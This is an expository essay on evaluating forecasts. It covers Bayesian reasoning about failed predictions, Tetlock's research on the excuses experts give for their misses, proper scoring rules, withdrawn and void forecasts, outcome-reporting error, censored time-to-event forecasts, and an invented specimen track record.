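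As with the coding tests, a failed prediction is easier to blame on an instrument whose faults usually cause failures than on one whose faults usually cause successes. The last row describes a prediction that people would have made even without the theory. Its failure would be surprising with or without the theory, so readers should mostly suspect the instrument.

When a theory is well trusted, a failed prediction counts more heavily against the instrument. If the theory starts at 0.95, the probability that the instrument works falls from 0.60 to 0.22, even though no one has inspected it. This is legitimate, and the theory's own revised probability, 0.86, already accounts for the likely fault. It is easy to count the same evidence twice by arguing that the instrument is probably faulty, so the failure can be ignored and the theory restored to 0.95.

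More failures help show whether the theory or the instrument is at fault, especially if they come from different instruments. After two failures on separate instruments, each with its own 0.60 chance of being sound, the probability of the original theory falls from 0.70 to 0.18. After two on the same instrument, it falls only to 0.29, because one fault could explain both. A forecaster who blames a new, unrelated fault for each failure needs every excuse to be right. If five independent excuses each have a 50% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 3%.

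### Dorling, Strevens and their critics

Dorling introduced this approach in a 1979 paper, partly to show when scientists can reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a blog post on the paper, traces the paper's questions to Lakatos. Dorling's example was the 19th-century discovery that the Moon's motion did not match calculations from Newton's theory. Those calculations assumed that the effect of the tides was too small to matter. Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the tides 0.6. After the failed prediction, the theory's probability was still about 0.9, but the assumption's had dropped to 0.003. This is because tides could easily explain the discrepancy, while no serious rival to Newton's theory predicted it.

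The calculation needs a chance of failure for every combination of true and false claims, and these numbers are often hard to estimate. In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler version, in which the failure shows only that the theory and the assumption are not both true. If they were independent beforehand, this gives

P(H | not both) = P(H) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H) × P(A))

The formula needs only the two starting probabilities. In the example, the theory's probability becomes 0.28 / 0.58, or 0.48, and the instrument's becomes 0.31. The more probable claim loses a smaller share of its probability, which seems sensible.

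Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks. The example supports them. Suppose that a failure does rule out the case where both claims are true. The full calculation then gives 0.39 for the theory and 0.45 for the instrument, so the theory loses more than the instrument, the opposite of the short formula's result. The short formula leaves out how likely the failure was in each remaining case. Failure is very likely (0.90) if the theory is false and the instrument is sound, but no more likely than not if the instrument is faulty. The formula is safe only when the failure was about equally probable in all the remaining cases. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a comparison of the two methods, also favors Dorling's.

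The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo objects to the whole approach. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, she argues that reconstructing an episode in Bayesian terms does not show which hypothesis to blame, and that scientists find out by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. She also called Dorling's exercise a "homework problem", a phrase that Hartmann (2024) describes as somewhat pejorative. The description fits because someone who knows that astronomers kept Newton's theory can usually find probabilities that justify that choice. Hartmann, who defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed either.

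Mayo is right that the audit identifies what caused the failure. In the example, only an audit can move the theory's probability from 0.42 to one of the more informative values. But audits take time, some are impossible, and people need an estimate to act on in the meantime. The calculation also shows beforehand whether an audit is worth doing. If the instrument's probability starts at 0.95, the failure leaves the theory's at 0.16, and an audit would probably lower it only to 0.115. Mayo's criticism about fitting numbers to a known answer is much weaker if forecasters publish their numbers before the outcome.

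### How experts explain failed forecasts

Tetlock's research suggests that experts rarely judge their own failures this evenly. In a project lasting almost 20 years, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics to forecast real events. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, participants usually rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing power, keeping it or growing stronger.

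In some exercises Tetlock also asked the experts how confident they were in their own view of the situation, and how likely each outcome would be if that view or a rival one were right. He used these answers to calculate how much each expert should change their confidence after the event, and compared that with how much they did. He divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. When the outcome went against them, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. If an expert's confidence should have fallen from 0.70 to 0.42, a typical fox's would have fallen to about 0.53 and a typical hedgehog's to about 0.65. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that hedgehogs sometimes became more confident in a view that had just failed.

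These percentages depend on the probabilities the experts gave in advance, which they did not always estimate carefully. Collins notes that when experts forecast an event, they almost always calculated the odds as if their own view were correct. The change that some of them resisted may therefore have been larger than it should have been, but this can't explain movement in the wrong direction.

Tetlock also recorded how experts defended their failed forecasts. Three common defences were:

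- **Almost right.** The predicted event nearly happened. People who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by 49.4% to 50.6%.
- **Off on timing.** The event will still happen, only later.
- **Outside shock.** The theory was sound, but something beyond its scope intervened.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, points out that any forecaster whose prediction has failed can say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

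Experts raised such doubts mainly about results they disliked. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right", Tetlock reported two studies of how experts respond to claims that history nearly took another course. They tended to reject these claims when they threatened their favoured explanation of the past, but accept them when they made a failed forecast look like a near miss. Experts who disliked ambiguity were especially likely to do this. In his studies of forecasts, too, the excuses came mainly from experts whose forecasts had failed. Those who had been right seldom suggested that they had been lucky or that the test was unsound.

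Some experts did not notice that their predictions had failed. *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* gives an example from the 1980s, when American liberals worried that President Reagan was pushing the Soviet Union towards harsher rule and conservatives thought that it would not change at all. Neither group expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's, yet afterwards virtually everybody felt that they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for example, said that American pressure had forced the change. Hindsight also led many experts in Tetlock's project to misremember their forecasts, though it affected foxes less.

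### When the excuses are right

All three defences can be true. Le Verrier defended Newton's theory by proposing an outside influence, Neptune, and he was right. A model that scores 69% against a threshold of 70% has come closer than one that scores 40%. Experts' lopsided use of these defences shows that they are biased, but it can't show that any particular defence is wrong.

A near miss is still a miss, but the margin of a failure can be evidence about the theory. In the example, a sound instrument gives a failure 5% of the time if the theory is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Suppose that near misses occur 4% of the time if the theory is true and 10% of the time if it is false, which leaves 1% and 80% for wide misses. A near miss then lowers the probability of the theory from 0.70 to only 0.48, while a wide miss lowers it to 0.03. So a forecaster who wants credit for near misses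 has to accept a much heavier penalty for wide ones. The same rule has to apply to successes, since a result of 71% against a threshold of 70% was nearly a failure.

How much a late event counts against a theory depends on whether the theory implied the date. If the date came from a detailed mechanism in the theory, as in the Parkfield forecast, the theory loses much of its support when the event comes a decade late. If the theory implied only that the event would happen, "off on timing" is a good defence, because the forecaster must have got the date from somewhere else and the error lies in that source.

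Outside shocks are weaker excuses than they appear, because a probability forecast should already allow for them. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance within five years is claiming that everything that could prevent it, shocks included, adds up to 10%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula for a risk that builds up over T periods:

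P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Here f is the chance in each period, and the periods are independent. A 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes 63.4% over a century. Similarly, a 5% yearly chance of a shock that would defeat the forecast becomes 23% over five years. The shock may still be a reason not to count the failure against the theory, but the forecaster's 90% confidence was too high from the start.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also tested how much near misses can matter. They used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not border changes. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if certain events that didn't happen had happened. The specialists' advantage grew when the researchers supposed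 that Iran had obtained the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they supposed a nuclear war before 2022.

Scoring everyone again under the same supposition is a much better way to treat "almost right" than accepting it from whoever asks. It shows how much the excuse is worth, and gives rivals the same benefit. But the choice of near misses can still decide who looks best, and historians disagree about how close the world came to many of them. The rescored results therefore belong beside the real ones and should not replace them. (The study was small and used a rough measure of expertise, as the researchers admit, so its result about specialists is tentative.)

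### Stating the doubts in advance

Forecasters should list the main auxiliary assumptions before the outcome and give each a probability. Otherwise, the easiest way to excuse a failed prediction is to decide afterwards that the instrument probably didn't work. A forecaster could still protect the theory by announcing strong doubts about the instrument beforehand, but then a success would also count for less. If the instrument is given a 0.20 probability of working, a failure lowers the theory's probability only from 0.70 to 0.62, but a success raises it only to 0.77. If the instrument is given 0.95, a success raises the theory's probability to 0.95. People who want credit for their successes therefore have a reason not to exaggerate their doubts.

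The record should also include the chance that the prediction would fail if the theory were false. A rival should estimate this number, because forecasters tend to reason from their own view and so judge it poorly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which competing schools agree in advance how far each will change its mind after each outcome. They suggest public scorecards, named after Lakatos, to encourage people to honour these agreements.

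Nobody can list every assumption. A catch-all entry such as "something else goes wrong, 10%" covers the rest, and its probability limits how much forecasters can later blame a failed prediction on an assumption they didn't list.

### Auditing successes as hard as failures

Don Moore, a psychologist who studies overconfidence, recommends reviewing forecasts once the outcome is known, whether they were right or wrong. In Nonrival's *Learning from forecasts that don't turn out well*, he warns against "resulting", or judging a decision only by how it turned out. The worked example shows what happens to people who review only their failures.

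Suppose a forecaster tests the theory with four different faulty instruments and gets two failures and two successes by chance. The forecaster audits the two failures, finds the faults and correctly sets those results aside. The successes look fine, so nobody checks them. Each success seems about three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Together they raise the probability of the theory from 0.70 to 0.95, even though the instruments provided no information and every audit was honest.

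Auditing everything would prevent this but may take too much work. An easier method is to choose at random which results to audit, before anyone knows how they turned out. If an audit happens only because someone objected to a failure, the record should include that reason, and a comparable success should get the same audit.

### Giving every excuse a test and a date

An excuse that nobody tests works like a permanent pardon. The forecaster should therefore write it as a new prediction, with its own criteria and deadline, and record what follows from each result. For the invented coding forecast, in which the best model passed 275 of 500 problems and needed 350, the entry might look like this:

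| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Excuse | The test rejects enough correct solutions to hide a true score of at least 70% |
| Made | 10 January, by the forecaster, after the miss |
| Listed in advance? | Yes. "The test marks solutions correctly": 0.60 |
| Test | Two engineers with no stake in the result regrade all 500 solutions without seeing the original marks |
| Date | 31 March |
| Excuse holds | At least 350 solutions are correct. The original score no longer counts against the theory |
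| Excuse fails | Fewer than 350 are correct. The theory takes the larger loss of confidence that goes with a sound measurement |
| No test by the date | The theory keeps the reduced probability it had straight after the miss |

The engineers regrade both the accepted and rejected solutions, because the test may also have let wrong answers through. Under the last row, a forecaster gains nothing by delaying. In the worked example, a forecaster who never arranged the audit would have to leave the theory at 0.42, and could not return it to 0.70 by saying the instrument might have been faulty.

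Some excuses, such as "it will happen eventually", can't be tested soon, so the forecaster should set a new date and give a probability that the event will happen by then. If that date also passes without the event, the record will contain two misses from the same theory. The second should usually count more against the theory, because the forecaster made that prediction knowing why the first had failed.

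## Scoring a record with withdrawn forecasts and missing outcomes

Readers deciding whether to trust a forecaster's next prediction need a summary of the whole record, including entries with no clear result. The usual summary is an average score, which a forecaster can easily improve by leaving out forecasts that would lower it.

### What a good scoring rule rewards

The Brier score, used in the earlier examples, is

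S(p, y) = (p − y)²

where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A record's score is the average over all its forecasts.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by giving their honest probability. Suppose someone believes an event has an 80% chance. Saying 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Saying either 60% or 100% gives a worse score, 0.20. A scoring rule is *proper* if no other answer has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other answer has a worse one. The documentation for scoringutils, a software package for scoring forecasts, classes the Brier score as strictly proper.

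Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper, such as the absolute difference between p and y (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018, *Properization*). Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance expects a penalty of 0.32 for forecasting 80% but only 0.20 for forecasting 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting a forecast as correct whenever it was on the right side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% earn the same credit. A track record therefore needs a score as well as a count of hits and misses.

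The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a perfect forecast scores 0, and one that gave the actual outcome a 0% chance scores minus infinity. A failed 99% forecast and a failed 99.9% forecast have similar Brier scores (0.98 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers log scores because they are more sensitive when probabilities are below 10% or above 90%.

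### Withdrawal in Metaculus's five-day example

Metaculus's example has three participants, including the one described earlier who withdrew after three days. The question stays open for five days, and the event happens.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Days it stood | Peer score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 80% | 1 to 5 | +96 | 1.0 |
| Bailey | 60% | 1 to 3 | +10 | 0.6 |
| Cedar | 20% | 2 to 5 | −106 | 0.8 |

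The peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same day, and higher is better. Coverage is the share of the question's lifetime during which the forecaster had a standing forecast. When Bailey withdraws, both stop growing, but neither is reduced. The community prediction, a median of the standing forecasts, falls from 60% to 50% on day 4.

Metaculus also calculates a baseline score, which compares each forecaster with a fixed 50% guess. If the event had not happened, Bailey would have lost about 6 points a day on that score for the first three days and nothing on the last two. Withdrawing can therefore limit only future losses. Readers also need the coverage of 0.6 to interpret Bailey's +10, because a modest total can come from a mediocre forecast or from a good one that stood only briefly.

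Bailey's withdrawal also changes Alex's peer score, which rises from 17 a day to 28 although Alex does nothing. Only Cedar, who was badly wrong, is left for comparison. The baseline score ignores the other forecasters, so Alex earns 14 on it every day. (The example gives Cedar −17 a day on this measure, which looks like a mistake, because the formula that fits the other two forecasters gives about −26.)

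### What deletion would hide

Suppose a poor forecaster publishes 20 forecasts at 90%, and only half the events happen. The average Brier score is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Shortly before the deadlines, the forecaster sees most of the failures coming and deletes eight of those forecasts. The remaining 12 average 0.14, which looks like an expert's score.

Now suppose the record keeps the eight forecasts and weights each one by the share of its question's lifetime that it was in force. If they were in force for 90% of that time, the average is 0.39, so withdrawing them barely improves the forecaster's score. A forecast that its author retracts because of an error should be scored the same way.

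Weighting by time lets a forecaster publish a bold number to attract attention and withdraw it the next day with almost no effect on the score. Reporting coverage next to the score would show readers this habit.

### Bounds for void outcomes

A withdrawn forecast usually still gets an outcome to score it against, but a void one does not. Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts at 80%. Of the events, 60 happened and 20 did not, and the other 20 forecasts are void. The Brier score on the 80 resolved forecasts is

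(60 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 80 = 0.19

We don't know how the void forecasts would have scored, but each would have received either 0.04 or 0.64, which limits the possible average for all 100.

| Assumption about the 20 void forecasts | Score over all 100 |
|---|---|
| All would have come true | 0.16 |
| 15 would have come true, the same rate as the others | 0.19 |
| 6 would have come true | 0.24 |
| None would have come true | 0.28 |

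The range from 0.16 to 0.28 includes 0.25, so this record does not prove that the forecaster is better than someone who always says 50%. But the forecaster would be no better only if at least 15 of the 20 void forecasts had failed.

When every forecast gives the same probability p, the width of the range is the share of void forecasts multiplied by |2p − 1|. Here that is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. If every forecast had been 50%, the width would be zero, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. At 99%, it would be almost 0.20. Void forecasts therefore create the most uncertainty in the records of confident forecasters. With the log score, a single void forecast at 100% would make the range infinite.

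### When voids flatter a record

Voids are harmless if their cause is unrelated to whether the forecast would have been right. For example, a government shutdown that stops agencies from collecting statistics probably removes forecasts that would have succeeded and failed in about the usual proportions. The record gets smaller, but its average stays about the same.

Void forecasts make a record look better than it is if failures are more likely than successes to be voided. This happens when a company publishes only good results, as in the earlier question about AI-written code, or when forecasters complain mainly about questions they are losing. If 14 of the 20 void forecasts above would have failed, the forecaster's true score is 0.24, which is worse than the published 0.19.

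Readers can use the judge's notes on which way the evidence leaned to estimate the score as if those leanings were correct. This estimate is only as reliable as the notes, so it should appear with the full range. A large gap between the estimate and the published score is a reason to look at how the voids arose.

Voids usually distort comparisons between forecasters less, because they remove the same question for everyone. Forecasters who choose their own questions are harder to compare. Suppose Ann answers ten easy questions and scores 0.10. Ben answers the same ten and scores 0.08, then answers ten hard ones and scores 0.30. Ben's average of 0.19 looks much worse than Ann's, although he did better on the ten questions they both answered.

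In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) handle missing forecasts by comparing models in pairs. For each pair, they use only the forecasts that both models made and divide one model's score by the other's. A model's relative score is the geometric mean of its ratios, so an average model gets 1. On the questions that Ann and Ben both answered, Ann's ratio to Ben is 1.25, which correctly ranks her behind him.

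### When the reported outcome may be wrong

Recorded outcomes are sometimes unreliable. Suppose the person recording outcomes gets each one wrong with probability 0.1, whether or not the event happened. An event with a true chance of 80% will then be recorded as happening 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A forecaster who says 74% will score better on average than one who says 80%, even though 80% is correct.

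Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that proper scoring rules have this problem in general. When observations contain errors, the rules favour good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth. His solution is to adjust the score. As Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, explain, the adjusted score must equal, on average, the score that the forecast would have received against the true outcome. With two possible outcomes, that condition gives two equations, and their solution is

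C(p, y) = [(1 − e) S(p, y) − e S(p, 1 − y)] / (1 − 2e)

Here y is the reported outcome. For a forecast of 80% and an error rate of 0.1, the corrected scores are:

- **Reported as having happened:** (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) / 0.8 = −0.035
- **Reported as not having happened:** (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.8 = 0.715

If the event really happened, the forecaster gets −0.035 nine times in ten and 0.715 once in ten. The average is 0.04, the same score the forecast would get with perfect reporting. If the event did not happen, the average is 0.64, which also matches the score with perfect reporting.

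A squared gap can't be negative, so −0.035 has no meaning for a single forecast. The correction works only on averages. It lowers the score for the 80 resolved forecasts above from 0.19 to 0.15, because some of the 20 reported failures were probably successes.

The correction also makes scores noisier. The gap between the scores for a reported success and a reported failure grows from 0.60 to 0.75. If e were 0.4, the gap would be 3.0, and averaging out the noise would take a very long record. If e were 0.5, the reports would be no better than coin flips, and the formula would divide by zero.

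### Other corrections for observation error

Naveau and Bessac propose working out how likely each true outcome is, given the recorded one, and averaging the ordinary scores with those probabilities as weights. If 80% of such events really happen, a reported success is genuine 97% of the time and scores 0.056, and a reported failure scores 0.455. The overall average is the same as with Ferro's correction, but the scores vary less, and with the Brier score they are never negative.

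The drawback is that someone has to supply the 80%. Ferro's correction needs only the error rate, but this one also needs the true frequency of the events. If evaluators take that number from the forecaster's probabilities, they will partly assume what they are trying to test.

A correction can also be improper. Brehmer and Gneiting examine a 2012 correction that let forecasters improve their scores by adding the measurement error to their own forecasts. They fix this by having the evaluator add the error to everyone's forecasts instead. In the yes-or-no example, the evaluator would change an 80% forecast to 74% and compare that with the reports. This method is easy to explain, but someone who always predicts the true outcome with certainty would still score 0.09 instead of 0, so scores from reliable and unreliable sources would not be comparable.

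Bessac and Naveau (2021) note in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* that research on forecast evaluation has rarely dealt with errors in the data used to check forecasts.

### When nobody knows the error rate

All these corrections need a value for e. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment*, which deals with weather observations, takes error rates from expert opinion or from "gold standard" data, a smaller, trusted set of observations. For a forecasting record, a judge could recheck a random sample of outcomes more carefully. If 5 out of 50 are wrong, e is about 0.10, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.04 to 0.21. The corrected score for the 80 forecasts could then be from 0.08 to 0.18, and the record should show that range.

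The forecaster must not choose the error rate e. In this example the corrected score falls from 0.19 when e is zero to 0.04 when e is 0.25, so a forecaster could make an ordinary record look excellent by claiming that the reports are unreliable. If nobody can estimate e, the honest course is to publish the uncorrected score with a warning, and perhaps corrected scores for a few plausible rates.

The formula also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally common. This is doubtful for tornadoes and aircraft icing, two of Ferro's examples. A tornado in an uninhabited area can easily go unreported, but people probably rarely report one that never happened. When the rates differ, evaluators need to estimate each one separately, which requires a larger sample.

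### Outcomes that change after publication

Some outcome figures are inaccurate at first and improve as more data arrive. Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, describe COVIDcast, a public US database that records both the day the events happened and the day it issued each version of a number. When a source revises a count, the database keeps the old version alongside the new one, so users can look up which figures were available on a given day.

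The revisions are large enough to affect scores. For measures based on medical insurance claims, the median gap between the first report and the final value was over 10%, and the numbers typically took about 30 days to get within 5% of the final value. Official case and death counts had fewer large revisions, but these were harder to predict. On 16 July 2020, for example, San Antonio, Texas, reported 4,810 old cases from the previous two weeks. A forecaster who had correctly predicted that day's new infections would have looked badly wrong.

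Reinhart and colleagues found that models developed and tested on finalised data seem more accurate than they will be in use. A forecaster working in real time has only the preliminary numbers, so anyone testing an old method on past events should give it the version of the data that was available at the time.

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams. According to its guide *Targets and horizons*, it scored every forecast against the data as they stood four weeks after the target date and ignored later revisions. Teams could also forecast the revisions within that period by estimating what the numbers for past weeks would be once the four weeks were up.

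### First-published or final values

A forecast's score can depend on which version of the data is used. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a country will report more than 10,000 cases in a certain week. The first figure is 9,600, the figure four weeks later is 10,300, and a year later it is 9,900. The forecast is a miss, then a hit, then a miss again, and its Brier score goes from 0.49 to 0.09 and back to 0.49.

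First-published values give quick, fixed results, and they are the right choice if the forecast was about what an agency would announce. But they also reward people for predicting reporting delays. Final values are usually closer to the truth, but they may take years, and no one can be sure that a value is final. Agencies may also change their definitions during a long wait, so the corrected number can measure something different.

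A fixed cut-off seems the best main rule for forecasts about real events. Four weeks would have been about right for the insurance data in COVIDcast, but too short for some official death counts, which changed substantially 30 to 60 or more days later. The cut-off should therefore depend on how long the source's past revisions have continued. The record can keep the score at the cut-off and show the score on later data in a second column. If the two scores differ greatly, readers know the result depends more on the data than on the forecaster.

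The source of outcome data needs to be chosen with the same care. Ramon and Ferro warn against choosing an observational dataset arbitrarily when checking seasonal forecasts, and measure the error this can cause.

### Removing suspicious data

Evaluators can also leave out values that look wrong. In their 2023 evaluation of forecasts from the European hub, Bosse and colleagues removed every observation the hub had marked as an anomaly, along with any remaining negative counts. On average, this removed 12.1 of the 92 weeks of case data for each location (13.2%) and 13.5% of the death data.

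Nobody could fairly score a forecast against a negative number of deaths. But a share of 13% is higher than the proportion of questions that Metaculus annuls, and here too the gaps may not be harmless. The gaps are harmless if the anomalies come only from reporting faults. If the people marking anomalies look for surprising values, they may also remove some real surges, which are the weeks when forecasts are most likely to fail. Evaluators should mark anomalies without seeing the forecasts and report scores with and without the anomalous values.

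Bosse and colleagues also removed a few forecasts, under 0.2% for each model, that were wildly wrong and had dominated the averages. They did this because they were studying scoring methods, and they say a regular evaluation should normally keep such forecasts. Occasional absurd forecasts make a model less useful, and its score should reflect that.

### Forecasts of when something will happen

Pending entries can also distort a record, because a forecast that an event will happen by a deadline can come true early but can rarely be proven wrong before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance of happening by 2030, and five have happened by the end of 2027. Scoring only those five gives a Brier score of 0.04, the best possible for an 80% forecast, even if the other five events never happen. The evaluator should wait until the deadline and score all ten together.

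Forecasts that give a probability for each possible date have the same problem, which statisticians call right-censoring. Some events have not happened by the time of the check, so we know only that their dates are later. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that the obvious approach can fail badly. They simulated 10,000 products with an average lifetime of six months. One forecaster, Hannah, used all the available information correctly. Another, Penny, had the same information but predicted failures too early.

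| What counts towards the score | Hannah | Penny |
|---|---|---|
| Only products that failed within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 |
| All products, up to month 6 | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| All products, up to month 12 | 0.479 | 0.558 |

Lower scores are better, so scoring only the failed products put Penny ahead. About 21% of the products had failed by month 4, and these were naturally the short-lived ones. A forecaster who always predicts early failure will score well on them.

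The sound method scores every case, but only up to the cut-off. For each moment before the cut-off, the evaluator compares the probability the forecaster gave to the event having happened by then with whether it had happened. The squared difference is the Brier score for that moment, and the total score is the sum of these over time. In a simple version, the evaluator does this once a year. Suppose two people forecast the same event, and the cut-off is the end of year 2.

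| Forecaster | Chance by end of year 1 | Chance by end of year 2 | Score if it hasn't happened by then | Score if it happens in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Bold | 50% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.29 |

If the event has not happened by the end of year 2, the bold forecaster is already well behind on score. The method therefore works before the event happens, and even if it never does. It would suit the moving AI dates described earlier, provided the forecasters publish probabilities for several dates and not just a median.

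A median can still be scored by treating any forecast or actual date after the cut-off as the cut-off itself. If the event has not happened after two years, medians of three years and ten years both get a perfect score for now. An average date can't be scored fairly this way. Two forecasters may give identical probabilities for the first two years but very different averages because of what they expect later, and nothing that happens in those two years can show which average is right.

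The choice of cut-off can also change which forecaster scores better. Taggart and colleagues included two forecasters, Omar, who knew a lot but predicted failures too late, and Muli, who knew less but used it correctly. Omar scored better when the cut-off was month 6, and Muli when it was month 12. Evaluators should therefore fix the cut-off in advance. The method also assumes the same cut-off for every forecast, so if a record contains forecasts from different years, evaluators should check each one at the same age, such as two years after its publication.

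These gaps can affect most of a record. When Taggart and colleagues applied the method to seven-day forecasts for Australian rivers, in over 81% of cases the river did not reach even the minor flood level within the seven days. Scoring only the actual floods would have left out most of the evidence, including every false alarm.

### A specimen track record

The table below covers an invented forecaster who has published 137 forecasts, all at 80%. It includes the 100 forecasts from the earlier example.

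| Status | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hit, deadline passed | 60 | 0.04 each |
| Miss | 20 | 0.64 each |
| Void | 20 | Outside the main score. The evidence leaned towards success in 6 cases and failure in 14 |
| Withdrawn | 12 | Scored at half weight, because each stood for half its question's lifetime. 3 of the events happened and 9 did not |
| Hit before the deadline | 7 | Held back until the deadline |
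| Pending | 18 | Not scored yet |

The scores go underneath, with a note that the outcomes are those published four weeks after each deadline.

| Forecasts included | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Hits and misses only | 0.19 |
| Hits, misses and withdrawn forecasts | 0.21 |
| The same plus voids, if the evidence leaned the right way | 0.26 |
| The same plus voids, best and worst cases | 0.18 to 0.29 |
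| For comparison: saying 50% every time | 0.25 |

This forecaster is clearly better than someone who always says 50% if we count only the hits and misses. Including the withdrawn forecasts shrinks the lead, and including the likely results of the void ones removes it.
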